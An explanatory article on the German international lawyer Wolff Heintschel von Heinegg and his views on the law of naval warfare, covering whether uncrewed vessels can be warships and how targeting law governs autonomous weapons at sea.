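# Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg on autonomous weapons and the law of naval warfare

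## Who is Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, and what does the law of naval warfare govern?

Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg is a German professor of international law who specialises in the law of naval warfare, which covers the rules on attack, blockade, capture and neutral shipping in wars at sea. Over the past decade or so he has also written about uncrewed vessels and weapons, including whether an uncrewed boat can be a warship and what the law requires of a weapon that selects its own targets. Naval lawyers follow his work on these questions partly because few people work in this field, and partly because he helped write several of the reference books they use.

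Sea drones have sunk Russian vessels in the war with Ukraine, including the corvette *Ivanovets*. According to *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, the most fundamental legal question is whether a sea drone is a warship or a means of warfare, meaning a weapon or a system that delivers one.

### Career

Heintschel von Heinegg wrote his 1989 doctoral thesis on a peacetime dispute in the Aegean, where Greece and Turkey disagree over how to divide the continental shelf and how the islands affect the boundary. His *List of Publications* shows that his work soon focused mainly on war at sea. In 1995 he published his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, on the law of naval warfare and neutrality.

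Heintschel von Heinegg taught at Augsburg and then took the chair of public law, with international law as its main subject, at the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). The International Society for Military Law and the Law of War's *CV Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg* (2018) lists him as dean of the Viadrina law faculty from 2004 to 2008 and vice-president of the university from 2008 to 2012. He was Stockton Professor at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in the academic years 2003/04 and 2012/13. He was rapporteur of the International Law Association's committee on maritime neutrality, and in May 2018 he became president of the military-law society.

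He no longer holds the chair. The staff page of his old department, Europa-Universität Viadrina's *Personen*, lists him as emeritus and Markus Beham as the chairholder. He still publishes, and his article "AI and Naval Operations" appears in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of the Naval War College's journal.

He spent much of his career among navies and military lawyers, which is relevant when weighing his views on weapons. But he also wrote the commentary for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a dozen articles of the Second Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects wounded and shipwrecked sailors. Most of those articles concern hospital ships.

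Only a small part of his very long publication list concerns uncrewed systems. The main items are a 2015 essay, two book chapters from 2018 (one of them in *Dehumanization of Warfare*, a volume he co-edited), a short post and a chapter from 2023, and the 2026 article. He also contributed a paper on maritime unmanned systems and artificial intelligence to the *5th Maritime Security Conference Proceedings* (2025), published by MARSEC COE, a NATO-affiliated centre in Istanbul. His older work on sea mines, which goes back to 1993, is also relevant because a mine, once laid and armed, explodes without any further human decision.

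### The manuals

In an expert manual, a group of specialists restates the law, usually as rules with a commentary. Heintschel von Heinegg worked on five of these manuals. He also co-wrote a handbook for the German navy, which is a different kind of document. The drafting committee roles given below come from his own list.

| Work | Year | Subject | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Remo Manual | 1995 | Armed conflict at sea | Drafting committee; wrote the explanation of the rules on stopping, searching and capturing ships |
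| German Commander's Handbook | 2002 (English version 2004) | Legal bases for German naval operations | Co-author, with Captain Unbehau |
| Harvard (HPCR) Manual | 2009 | Air and missile warfare | Drafting committee |
| Tallinn Manual | 2013 | Cyber warfare | Drafting committee |
| Oslo Manual | 2020 | Selected topics in the law of armed conflict | Drafting committee |
| Newport Manual | 2023 (second edition 2025) | Naval warfare | One of nine authors, then one of four editors |

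The San Remo Manual grew out of a series of expert meetings, each on one part of the law. Specialists met in Bochum in 1989 to discuss which ships and objects a navy may attack, in Toulon in 1990 on methods and means of combat, in Bergen in 1991 on search and capture, and in Ottawa in 1992 on the areas of sea where belligerents may fight. Heintschel von Heinegg edited the published reports of all four meetings.

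A smaller team wrote the Newport Manual. James Kraska of the Naval War College, one of its authors, describes the process in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). Nine authors from several countries wrote the first edition, and practitioners and scholars from elsewhere reviewed it. In May 2024 about forty people, including representatives of many states, came to a one-day workshop in Newport to criticise the text. Four of the original authors then edited the second edition.

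A manual written by a group of professors and naval officers is not binding, even when officials attend the workshop, because states make international law, by agreeing to treaties or through custom. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of scholars are only a "subsidiary means" of finding out what the law is. A commander's handbook has a different standing because a state issues it to its own forces. It is also evidence of what that state takes the law to be, while a manual by private experts is such evidence only if states adopt its rules as their own. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* describes the US edition of March 2022, a joint publication of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard.

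A manual can still change the law indirectly. Instructors on the Naval War College's naval warfare courses use the Newport Manual as "one of our principal references", a Coast Guard lawyer who helped run one of the courses said in the U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law Hosts International Naval Warfare Workshop in Portugal*. Japanese and Korean naval colleges have translated it. Officers who learn a rule from the manual may later apply it at sea or write it into their own navy's instructions. What navies do is one of the two elements of customary law, so a rule that began as the opinion of nine people could become law if enough states follow it and accept it as binding.

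This is why authors argue over whether a manual should contain only *lex lata*, the law as it is, or also *lex ferenda*, the law as they would like it to be. A commentary in Defense One (2023) criticized the San Remo Manual for including many "progressive statements" that do not reflect what states do, such as special protection for vessels engaged in protecting the marine environment. It also faulted the manual, written in the 1990s, for failing to foresee uncrewed warships. The Newport Manual was intended to restate only existing law. Others preferred to revise the San Remo Manual, and the Naval War College hosted a conference on revising it in December 2019 (Steele, 2019, *U.S. Naval War College Hosts Conference on Revisions to Legal Manual*).

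Heintschel von Heinegg helped write both the criticized manual and the one meant to improve on it. This is some evidence of his standing, but because the manuals share some authors, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Praise from within the field calls for similar caution. The blogger who introduced Letts's *Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2025) called the four editors "the world's top experts in this area", and in the same introduction called David Letts, one of the four, a friend.

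### What belligerents may do at sea

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. These rules are the same whether or not a state was entitled to go to war. In the second edition of the Newport Manual, the editors added a footnote to stress that Russia and Ukraine have equal rights and duties as belligerents, whoever started the war.

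The law of naval warfare is the part of IHL that deals with the sea, and it differs from the rules on land in some important ways. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, notes that its targeting rules mainly concern platforms: an attacker at sea asks whether a ship is a lawful target, and much less often whether a particular person is. Kraska counts four overlapping bodies of law that a naval lawyer has to know:

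- the law of the sea
- the law of armed conflict at sea, including blockade
- prize law, on the capture of ships and cargoes
- the law of maritime neutrality

Much of the law of naval warfare is old, and states wrote part of it into treaties in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *The humanity compass*, the ICRC legal advisers Smit and Thynne (2025) point out that the law developed before anyone could anticipate the scale of today's maritime trade, but they still consider the framework robust. Navies still have a use for it. In *The Second Tanker War*, Kraska devotes a chapter to blockade, prize and targeting in the recent naval war with Iran.

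Belligerent rights are the rights a state at war has at sea, chiefly to attack the enemy and to stop, search and capture ships. Stops, searches and captures also affect neutral states, which take no part in the war. A neutral state must not give either side military help or let either use its waters as a base, and in return the warring states must not fight in those waters. Its merchant ships may keep trading, even with a country at war, but they must submit to inspection.

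The Newport editors cite an example from the Black Sea. A Russian corvette stopped and searched the *Şükrü Okan*, a Turkish-owned freighter under the flag of Palau, as it crossed Bulgaria's exclusive economic zone. In that zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state controls fishing and other resources but has no general right to keep foreign navies out. The freighter was neutral because Palau was neutral.

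In a search of this kind, the warship orders the merchant ship to stop and sends a boarding party to check its papers and cargo. If everything is in order, the merchant ship sails on. If it is carrying contraband, meaning goods of military use bound for the enemy, the warship may capture it and take it to port, where a prize court decides whether the owners lose the ship or the cargo. When a search on the spot is too difficult or dangerous, the warship may order the merchant ship to a port for inspection. A merchant ship that resists by force, or keeps going after a warning, risks attack. The warship could not lawfully have done any of this a few miles closer to the coast, inside Bulgaria's territorial sea.

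The Newport editors hold that even a minimal use of armed force by one state against another creates an international armed conflict. They leave open whether the whole law of naval warfare, including prize law, then applies automatically. If it did, a single exchange of fire could give both navies a right to search merchant ships from the rest of the world.

### Warships and custom

The Russian corvette could do this because it was a warship. In Heintschel von Heinegg's *Year Ahead* (2023), a short post on uncrewed vessels, he puts the rule strictly: only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea. (Military aircraft may also attack and intercept ships, but no other kind of vessel has the full set of rights.) For the definition he turns to Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship must meet four conditions:

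1. It is a ship "belonging to the armed forces of a State".
2. It bears "the external marks distinguishing such ships of its nationality".
3. It is "under the command of an officer duly commissioned by the government", whose name is in the service list or its equivalent.
4. It is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The conditions let other ships recognise a warship, and they tie its conduct to a state through people whom that state can order and punish. An uncrewed vessel can easily satisfy the first two. The requirements for a commander and a crew are harder to meet, since the article's drafters plainly had people on board in mind.

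Article 29 opens with the words "for the purposes of this Convention", and the convention is mainly about the sea in peacetime. The United States has never joined it. A lawyer who wants to apply the definition in wartime, and to every state, therefore has to show that it is also customary law. Heintschel von Heinegg maintains that it is.

Customary law forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. If navies salute each other at sea only out of courtesy, no legal duty to salute follows. Once a custom exists, it binds all states except those that persistently objected while it was forming. Custom can also change as practice changes, and in the 2023 post Heintschel von Heinegg urges navies to enter uncrewed vessels in their registers of warships to bring about such a change. Registration would supply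 the practice, but other states would still have to accept the entries as legally correct.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An unmanned maritime system (UMS) is a surface or underwater craft with no one on board. It can be remotely controlled, automated or autonomous. A person elsewhere steers a remotely controlled craft over a data link and decides when to use its weapons. An automated system follows a fixed instruction when a set condition occurs, as a magnetic mine does when a steel hull passes over it. An autonomous system works out its own course of action from sensor data, within limits that people set beforehand, so its operators may know its purpose but not exactly what it will do.

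The boundaries are blurry, and officials often use a scale instead. According to MARSEC COE, the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping) used four degrees of automation in a review of its rules for merchant ships, completed in 2022.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on which functions the machine performs alone. A patrol boat that finds its own way across the Black Sea while an officer ashore approves every shot is autonomous only in navigation. A frigate with two hundred sailors on board, however, may carry a defensive gun that, once switched on, selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. That gun raises the legal questions about autonomous attack even though the frigate is clearly a warship.

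## Can an uncrewed vessel be a warship?

Heintschel von Heinegg thinks an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, and he has grown more confident about this. In 2016 he wrote that it "would be possible" to treat an unmanned maritime system (UMS) as a warship. By 2024 he was arguing that the definition does not require a warship to have people on board. Other naval lawyers disagree, mostly because of the phrase "manned by a crew" in Article 29.

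### What depends on warship status

In his 2023 post, Heintschel von Heinegg warns that a navy might have no right to use a UMS for wartime attacks or captures if the UMS fails the Article 29 test. He makes an exception for a UMS that is an "integral component" of a surface ship or submarine. In that case, the crewed vessel exercises the right, and the UMS is part of its equipment.

This argument works for captures but seems too strong for attacks. Navies attack with mines and torpedoes, which don't need to be warships. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, point out that an armed UMS is a means of warfare, so a state may use it wherever it could lawfully use a torpedo, missile or mine. *From technology to law* takes much the same view, that the state has the right to attack and the sea drone is one of the means it uses. Heintschel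 von Heinegg accepted in 2016 that a UMS used for attack is a means of warfare, but he wrote in 2024 that UMS without warship status could not conduct attacks.

Warship status therefore matters most for control over merchant ships. Unlike a torpedo, an uncrewed boat could hail a neutral freighter and order it into port, but somebody would have to go aboard to check the papers and the cargo. *From technology to law* therefore expresses doubt that a fully uncrewed craft could carry out a search in practice, even if it were legally a warship.

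### Peacetime

Whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship matters much less in peacetime. Heintschel von Heinegg holds that an unmanned maritime system has sovereign immunity if armed forces operate it for exclusively governmental, non-commercial purposes, so other states may not board it, seize it or otherwise interfere with it. It has this immunity because it is state property, whether or not it is a warship or even a ship.

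He made this case at a round table in Sanremo in September 2016, and his paper appears in the proceedings, *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (De Vidts and Beruto, 2017). On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that a US government ship, USNS *Bowditch*, was operating in the South China Sea, 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. The drone had been collecting data on salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. The incident is weak evidence for either side's view of the law, since China could have had diplomatic reasons for returning the drone.

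States have disagreed about how far the immunity extends. According to Schmitt and Goddard, under the German navy's 2002 handbook a UMS has immunity to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it. Heintschel von Heinegg co-wrote that handbook, but in 2016 he supported the broader American position that a UMS has its own immunity regardless of what launched it, though he found this hard to apply to a craft tethered to its mother ship. Schmitt and Goddard also consider the American position sound.

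His claim about navigation is weaker. In 2016 he thought it "safe to conclude" that UMS have the same passage rights as ships, including innocent passage, the right to cross another state's territorial sea without threatening that state. He acknowledged that only the United States had said so, and relied on other states' use of UMS. But a navy that surveys its own harbour with an underwater drone is not claiming a right to send the drone through a neighbour's waters. By 2023 he claimed only that UMS "arguably" have these rights.

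Passage rights belong to ships, and it is unclear whether a UMS is one. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", and definitions in other treaties vary. An oil-pollution treaty covers almost anything that floats, while a treaty on ship registration covers only vessels that carry goods or passengers in international trade. Schmitt and Goddard note that, under the UN convention, each ship should also have a qualified master and officers. In 2017 they thought it was too early for a firm conclusion. *From technology to law* accepts that a sea drone can be a ship, but argues that one classified as a weapon has no right of innocent passage.

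Warship status can also affect a state's right to use force. The same article explains that violence against a warship may amount to an armed attack, which entitles the flag state to use force in self-defence, whereas destroying a weapon would not in itself have that effect. A navy that registered hundreds of cheap boats as warships would therefore have many more occasions to claim self-defence.

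### How his position changed

Heintschel von Heinegg has worked on the subject since at least March 2012, when the Naval War College brought 25 technologists and lawyers to Newport for two days. He led the discussion of the law of armed conflict, and another professor led the one on legal status (Norris, *Legal Issues Relating to Unmanned Maritime Systems*, 2013). The organisers wanted to identify the open issues and did not expect to resolve them all. In 2023, Heintschel von Heinegg called the result "not necessarily conclusive".

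In the 2016 paper, Heintschel von Heinegg calls unmanned maritime systems "craft" because he expects that many states would refuse to recognise them as ships. He suggests that governments issue a joint statement treating them as vessels, which would avoid having to amend any treaty. Whatever their status, he argues, neutral ships will meet these craft on the high seas in wartime, so the craft should be identifiable as belonging to a belligerent's armed forces, and the people who control or pre-program them should be under military discipline. He leaves only the question of warship status, and the rights that depend on it, unresolved. In the abstract of his 2018 book chapter on the same question, *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, he still calls the legal status "unsettled" and a possible obstacle to the exercise of belligerent rights.

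By January 2023 he thought "the time [was] ripe to rule off the discussion" among academics. He argued that navies should simply register UMS as warships, and that this would "eventually" make them warships under customary law.

About a year later he made a different argument in *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, a Lieber Institute post in memory of an Israeli colleague who had worked on the San Remo Manual. He says there that Article 29 does not require a ship to be manned at all. The definition goes back to the Paris Declaration of 1856, in which states abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. Privateers often hired criminals as crew. He argues that states put the emphasis "not on manning but on military discipline", and that a state can discipline people who operate a boat remotely.

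The two arguments do not fit together very well. Saying that UMS will "eventually" become warships through practice suggests that they were not warships in January 2023, but if the definition never required people on board, practice had nothing to change. The timing adds to the problem, because *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which he co-wrote as a restatement of existing law, appeared in May 2023 and already recognised every state's right to designate a UMS as a warship.

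They can be reconciled under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, by which lawyers interpreting a treaty take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. Registration would then confirm a reading that the text already allowed. But the practice must establish agreement among the parties, and the United States, whose practice is clearest, is not a party to the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

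### Does the crew have to be on board?

The history gives him some support. Hague Convention VII of 1907, which set the conditions for converting merchant ships into warships, requires the crew to be subject to military discipline but does not specify where they must be. That omission does not prove much, because nobody in 1907 was thinking of a crew that stayed ashore.

*From technology to law* starts from the same history and reaches the opposite conclusion. It agrees that an officer can command a vessel remotely, because no ordinary definition of "command" requires the commander to be present. But it treats the physical presence of a crew as decisive and says that Article 29 explicitly requires it. This is an overstatement, as the words "on board" do not appear in the article. It is also not obvious why the crew must be present if the commander need not be. On this view, a sea drone could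 become a warship if the navy put a few sailors on it just to work the guns, which seems a strange place to draw the line if the purpose is to keep force at sea under state control.

Still, the ordinary meaning of "manned" is a serious problem for Heintschel von Heinegg's position. People call these craft "unmanned" because nobody is on board, even when a full team operates them from shore. Schmitt and Goddard rely on this plain reading. They thank him for his help with their article, but conclude that as things stand UMS "cannot be warships", even if they are ships, though they add that the criteria may soften in time. In the abstract of *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, they call warship status merely unlikely.

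His reading is at least plausible for a remotely controlled boat, which has identifiable operators whom a state can order and punish. It is harder to defend for a boat that makes its own decisions for weeks. *From technology to law* argues that such a boat cannot qualify because software cannot hold an officer's commission. This argument leaves out the more natural candidate for commander, the officer who sends the boat out and sets its limits. The second edition of the Newport Manual allows for a human commander of this kind. Kraska, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes a new passage saying that an autonomous vessel "may still be under the command of an officer", with a crew on another ship or ashore. But if the boat acts independently of human decisions, it is unclear what that crew would do, or how little it could do and still count as manning the boat.

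Others would decide a vessel's status case by case. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (2024), an article from a maritime security think tank, says legal status varies with whether a navy operates a vessel as a warship, as a non-commercial government vessel or as an accessory to a conventional warship. This approach suits the variety of uncrewed craft, since a small drone that maps the seabed hardly needs to be a warship. It does not settle whether a navy may operate an uncrewed boat as a warship, and the article calls the legal status of such vessels uncertain.

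### The expert manuals

The 2009 Harvard (HPCR) manual on air and missile warfare addresses a similar problem by defining a military aircraft as one that a disciplined crew controls, mans or preprograms. It therefore includes uncrewed combat aircraft among the aircraft that may attack. Heintschel von Heinegg was on the drafting committee, and his 2016 remarks about people who control or pre-program UMS follow the same approach. The analogy is limited because no treaty in force defines a military aircraft in this way. The committee could therefore choose its own wording, whereas at sea it would have had to deal with Article 29.

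The Oslo Manual of 2020, which he also helped draft, leaves the question open. Its commentary describes warship status as unsettled, in nearly the same words as his 2016 paper. Under the manual's rule, a belligerent may still use a UMS to attack and to exercise other belligerent rights if a state's armed forces operate it, it bears that state's military markings, and people under regular armed forces discipline control or deploy it. The Oslo experts would therefore give a UMS the rights of a warship without calling it one, and they drop the requirement that a commissioned officer command it. This is convenient for navies, but hard to reconcile with the rule that only warships have belligerent rights.

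The Newport Manual goes further on status, but it classifies the "remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable" boats that Russia and Ukraine have used as weapons, not as potential warships. *From technology to law*, which quotes this passage, objects that Article 29 contains no such test. That is true, but the distinction makes practical sense because a boat that blows itself up against a hull works like a torpedo. The distinction works less well for newer boats. In 2025, media reported that Ukrainian Magura sea drones had shot down a Russian helicopter and a Su-30 fighter, and a boat that fires missiles at aircraft looks more like a small fighting vessel than a munition.

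Experts revising the San Remo Manual have been less receptive. In his 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" at one of their meetings to counting certain UMS as warships. He declines to speculate about the reasons, so the post gives only his side of the argument. He adds that he is no longer in the group, and that some members had left to write the Newport Manual because they were unhappy with the slow pace and the limits on changing the rules. The Newport Manual is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus on uncrewed warships, since it drew some of the experts most willing to change the old rules.

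The revision of the San Remo Manual began in 2019, was delayed by the pandemic and a shortage of money, and is still unfinished. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual Project Statement* of December 2024 announced a new drafting committee under Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, a review of the expert group's membership and a plan to finish during 2027. The experts met again in September 2025, according to the Institute's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*, and Smit and Thynne described the update as still under way that October. Heintschel von Heinegg may no longer face the same opposition after the change in membership.

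### Would registration work?

Entering a boat in a register does not by itself satisfy any of the conditions in Article 29. The "service list" in the article is a list of officers, not ships. Hague Convention VII requires a state that converts a merchant ship into a warship to announce the conversion in its list of warships, but this is in addition to the requirements for a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew.

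Registration can therefore help only as evidence of how states understand the law, and one navy's list is not enough. No fixed number of states is required, but in its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests were specially affected. For belligerent rights, those would include the big naval powers and probably also the states with large merchant fleets, since uncrewed boats would be stopping their ships.

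Known practice falls well short of this:

- **United States.** Since 2022 the navy's handbook has accepted that the commander and crew of a warship may be elsewhere. Parmley and Pedrozo explain for the Lieber Institute that a UMS that will engage in hostilities must either be a designated warship or operate from one, and that the Chief of Naval Operations decides on designation.
- **Australia.** The navy's classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems under "naval vessels", a broader category than warships.
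- **Ukraine.** It generally calls its Magura boats drones or weapons, and *From technology to law* found no public evidence that it had registered them as ships at all.

There may be more practice than this, since many naval registers are not public, but secret entries do little to show other states what a navy believes the law is. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary from a Beijing-based research group, criticizes the American position, describing the handbook as an attempt to "unilaterally make international law". The commentary suggests that wide acceptance is not assured, although it is not an objection by the Chinese government.

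The joint statement that Heintschel von Heinegg proposed in 2016 would help with this, and his case for registration would be stronger if he combined the two. Even then, the concern raised in *From technology to law*, that states could classify craft however they liked, would be reasonable. The paper urges states other than the major naval powers to say publicly what they think the law is.

### Two boats

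Suppose a frigate is looking for contraband in wartime and orders a neutral freighter to stop. The frigate launches a small uncrewed boat, which inspects the freighter's hull and watches for crew throwing cargo overboard while sailors from the frigate go aboard. According to Heintschel von Heinegg, the American handbook, and Schmitt and Goddard, the frigate is exercising the right of search, and the uncrewed boat, like the inflatable that carries the boarding party, needs no status of its own.

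Now suppose a larger uncrewed boat is patrolling alone, several hundred miles from any crewed warship. This is technically realistic, since Schmitt and Goddard describe the *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre American vessel that can operate for three months at a time with a human supervising. An officer ashore uses the boat's loudspeaker to order the freighter to a port for inspection. Under the Newport Manual, the order can be lawful if the state has designated the boat as a warship and the officer and crew ashore meet the other conditions. Under the Oslo Manual, it can be lawful even without the designation. As Schmitt and Goddard and *From technology to law* read Article 29, the order would be unlawful, because the boat is not a warship and is not helping one.

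The freighter's captain has to decide whether to obey the order without knowing which view is right. If the order is lawful, ignoring it risks an attack on the ship. If it is unlawful, the captain may sail on, and the belligerent would violate neutral rights by using force to stop the ship.

The first boat could also end up in the second boat's position. Schmitt and Goddard say that the right remains the entitled ship's own only if that ship in fact keeps control of the UMS. A boat that leaves the frigate, loses its data link and goes on challenging merchant ships by itself would no longer meet that condition, even though it started out as part of the frigate's equipment.

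## When may an autonomous weapon lawfully attack at sea?

Heintschel von Heinegg holds that an autonomous weapon may attack at sea under the same rules as a crewed warship. In the abstract of his 2018 chapter, he argues that unmanned maritime systems used for attack are means of warfare, that they are not unlawful in themselves "even if semi-autonomous or autonomous", and that their use must comply with targeting law. He sets out the reasoning in his 2016 paper in the Sanremo proceedings edited by De Vidts and Beruto. That paper has the same title and almost the same footnotes as the chapter.

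Heintschel von Heinegg distinguishes between weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, regardless of who uses it or where, while targeting law determines whether a particular attack is lawful. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it still breaks the law. Any attack with a poison gas shell is unlawful because the weapon itself is illegal.

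How much his claim covers depends on what counts as autonomous. Dinstein and Dahl (2020), in *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict*, reserve the word for a system that applies "human-like reasoning" to whether, how and when to attack, and they knew of none at the time. They call a weapon that finds and engages targets within preset limits "highly automated". The ICRC (2026) and many states use a broader definition of autonomous that includes both kinds. In 2016 Heintschel von Heinegg wrote only of unmanned maritime systems with "a certain degree of autonomy", so his reasoning fits highly automated weapons best.

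### Is the weapon itself lawful?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three general prohibitions that matter here. States may not use weapons that:

- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering
- can be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment
- cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or have effects that the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires

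Heintschel von Heinegg thinks that no existing naval weapon would cause the kind of environmental damage the law forbids, and he focuses mostly on whether unmanned maritime systems (UMS) can direct their weapons at lawful targets. He points out that UMS carry weapons much like modern mines and torpedoes. These home in on magnetic, electromagnetic or other signatures, "allowing for a sufficiently reliable identification" of lawful targets. He concludes that UMS are lawful means of warfare, whether or not they have some autonomy.

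This argument is convincing for UMS as a class. To prove that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, a critic would have to show that nobody could aim it properly in any normal setting, and a torpedo-armed vehicle in the open ocean is an easy counterexample. But Heintschel von Heinegg gives no evidence of how reliable the signatures are, and their reliability varies a lot. A magnetic sensor, for example, can detect a large steel hull without distinguishing a frigate from a tanker.

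He has also changed his mind about the environmental prohibition. In the 2016 paper he called all three prohibitions customary, which would bind states outside the Protocol too. In his 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, he approves of the Newport Manual's "more cautious approach", under which the environmental prohibition binds only states that have joined the relevant treaties. The change matters little for an ordinary torpedo.

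### What does each attack require?

For attacks by UMS, the Sanremo paper has five requirements:

1. The system or its operator must be able to verify that the target is lawful.
2. The system or its operator must be able to determine how likely collateral damage is.
3. The attack may not go ahead if the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage.
4. If some collateral damage is still likely, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it.
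5. The attacker must give an effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit one.

**Distinction.** The duty to verify comes from the principle of distinction, under which only military objectives are lawful targets. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Enemy warships qualify by their nature, so a machine that reliably recognises a class of enemy frigate has done most of the work. (It must still hold fire if the frigate surrenders.)

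Merchant ships are much harder for an autonomous weapon to identify as lawful targets than warships are. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, note that a merchant ship can become a target by contributing effectively to military action, refusing an order to stop or resisting a search. They question how an autonomous craft would establish that a ship had done any of these things. An acoustic signature doesn't show what a ship is carrying or whether its captain understood an order. Unless the craft has another way to find out, its commander should restrict it to attacking warships or have a person make the decisions about merchant ships.

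Requirements 2 and 3 apply the rule of proportionality. Heintschel von Heinegg expects this rule to rarely prevent an attack by a UMS, since most targets at sea are "not surrounded by civilian or specially protected objects". That is true of a submarine in mid-ocean but less so of a ship in harbour. Russia and Ukraine have both used explosive boats against ships in port and against bridges.

A weapon's sensors may detect a ferry near the target, but judging the military advantage of sinking the target requires the commander's knowledge of the wider campaign. There is also no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand how much risk to civilians the target would justify, and that decision has to remain sound for as long as the weapon is active.

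The Newport Manual prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive collateral damage but has no separate principle of proportionality. According to Kraska's 2025 summary for the Lieber Institute, the second edition clarifies that the rule applies differently at sea than on land. Heintschel von Heinegg notes in his 2024 post that the manual does not count economic losses from damage to a submarine communication cable as collateral damage. An uncrewed vehicle sent to cut a cable could therefore cause great commercial harm without violating the prohibition, provided the cable was a lawful target.

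**Precautions.** Article 57 of the Protocol generally requires "feasible" precautions, but for operations at sea it requires "reasonable" ones. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the "reasonable" standard covers only naval operations that may affect civilians on land without being directed at targets there. When ships fight ships, customary law applies and requires feasible precautions, so on his reading navies cannot use the word "reasonable" to justify being less careful. The practical effect may be small, since the ICRC's commentary describes the difference between the two words as a "tenuous nuance".

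Heintschel von Heinegg expects two of the usual precautions to matter little for UMS. An attacker should choose the weapon that endangers civilians least, but in 2016 he thought UMS would probably never carry more than one type. That prediction looks doubtful, since a vessel the size of the *Sea Hunter* has room for both a gun and missiles. He thinks the duty to warn applies mainly to UMS that lay mines, especially in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone.

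His list leaves out the Article 57 duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the collateral damage would be excessive. This may be the hardest precaution for an autonomous weapon because it requires continued monitoring of the attack. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so nobody may be able to recall a submerged vehicle once it is on its way. Either the vehicle has to recognise the problem itself, or the commander has to choose a mission in which one is very unlikely to arise.

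### The Oslo experts on human supervision

The Oslo Manual applies distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions to attacks by autonomous weapons (Rule 41) and by UMS (Rule 53). More controversially, Dinstein and Dahl say in the commentary that IHL does not specifically require a person "in the loop", who decides on each shot, or "on the loop", who watches and can override the machine. If the weapon can comply with targeting law without that person, its use can be lawful.

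The experts do not expect every weapon to be capable of this. If a weapon needs a human supervisor to comply, they say, the supervisor must have enough time and a good enough connection to intervene. An officer nominally watching forty boats may be unable to stop any of them, and the legal case for using them would then be weak.

They also write that a fairly simple machine, without human-like reasoning, is enough if a commander can limit the weapon to a time and place where everyone present is certainly a lawful target. Elsewhere, an autonomous weapon would have to judge both whether the target is lawful and whether attacking it is lawful in the circumstances. The second judgement is much more demanding because it includes proportionality.

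### Mines and torpedoes

Heintschel von Heinegg excludes mines and torpedoes from his definition of unmanned maritime systems (UMS) because Hague Convention VIII of 1907 already regulates them, and because a navy normally intends to recover a UMS but not a torpedo. They are still the best precedent for his argument, because navies have used them for more than a century without anyone approving each explosion.

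The convention was a response to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both sides used contact mines extensively and without restriction. It requires anchored mines to become harmless when they break loose, and unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Torpedoes must become harmless when they miss. States that lay anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

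The text covers only contact mines, but Nasu and Letts explain that its basic restrictions now govern all naval mines. They cite, among others, a chapter by Heintschel von Heinegg on mine warfare and the German naval handbook he co-wrote. The general rules also apply, and Letts (2014) examined mines under distinction, proportionality and precautions in *Beyond Hague VIII*.

Some mines already come close to being autonomous weapons. The American CAPTOR mine lay underwater until it detected the acoustic signature of a hostile submarine, then launched a torpedo at it. Nobody chose the particular submarine, so if using the mine was lawful, the law has no general rule that a person must select each target.

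Naval mines are a limited precedent. A minefield stays in place, so a navy can announce its location and merchant ships can go around it. A navy cannot chart a vehicle that roams for weeks in the same way, and announcing the vehicle's position would remove much of the benefit of using it. The 1907 rules also provide for a good deal of human control, although people exercise it before the explosion.

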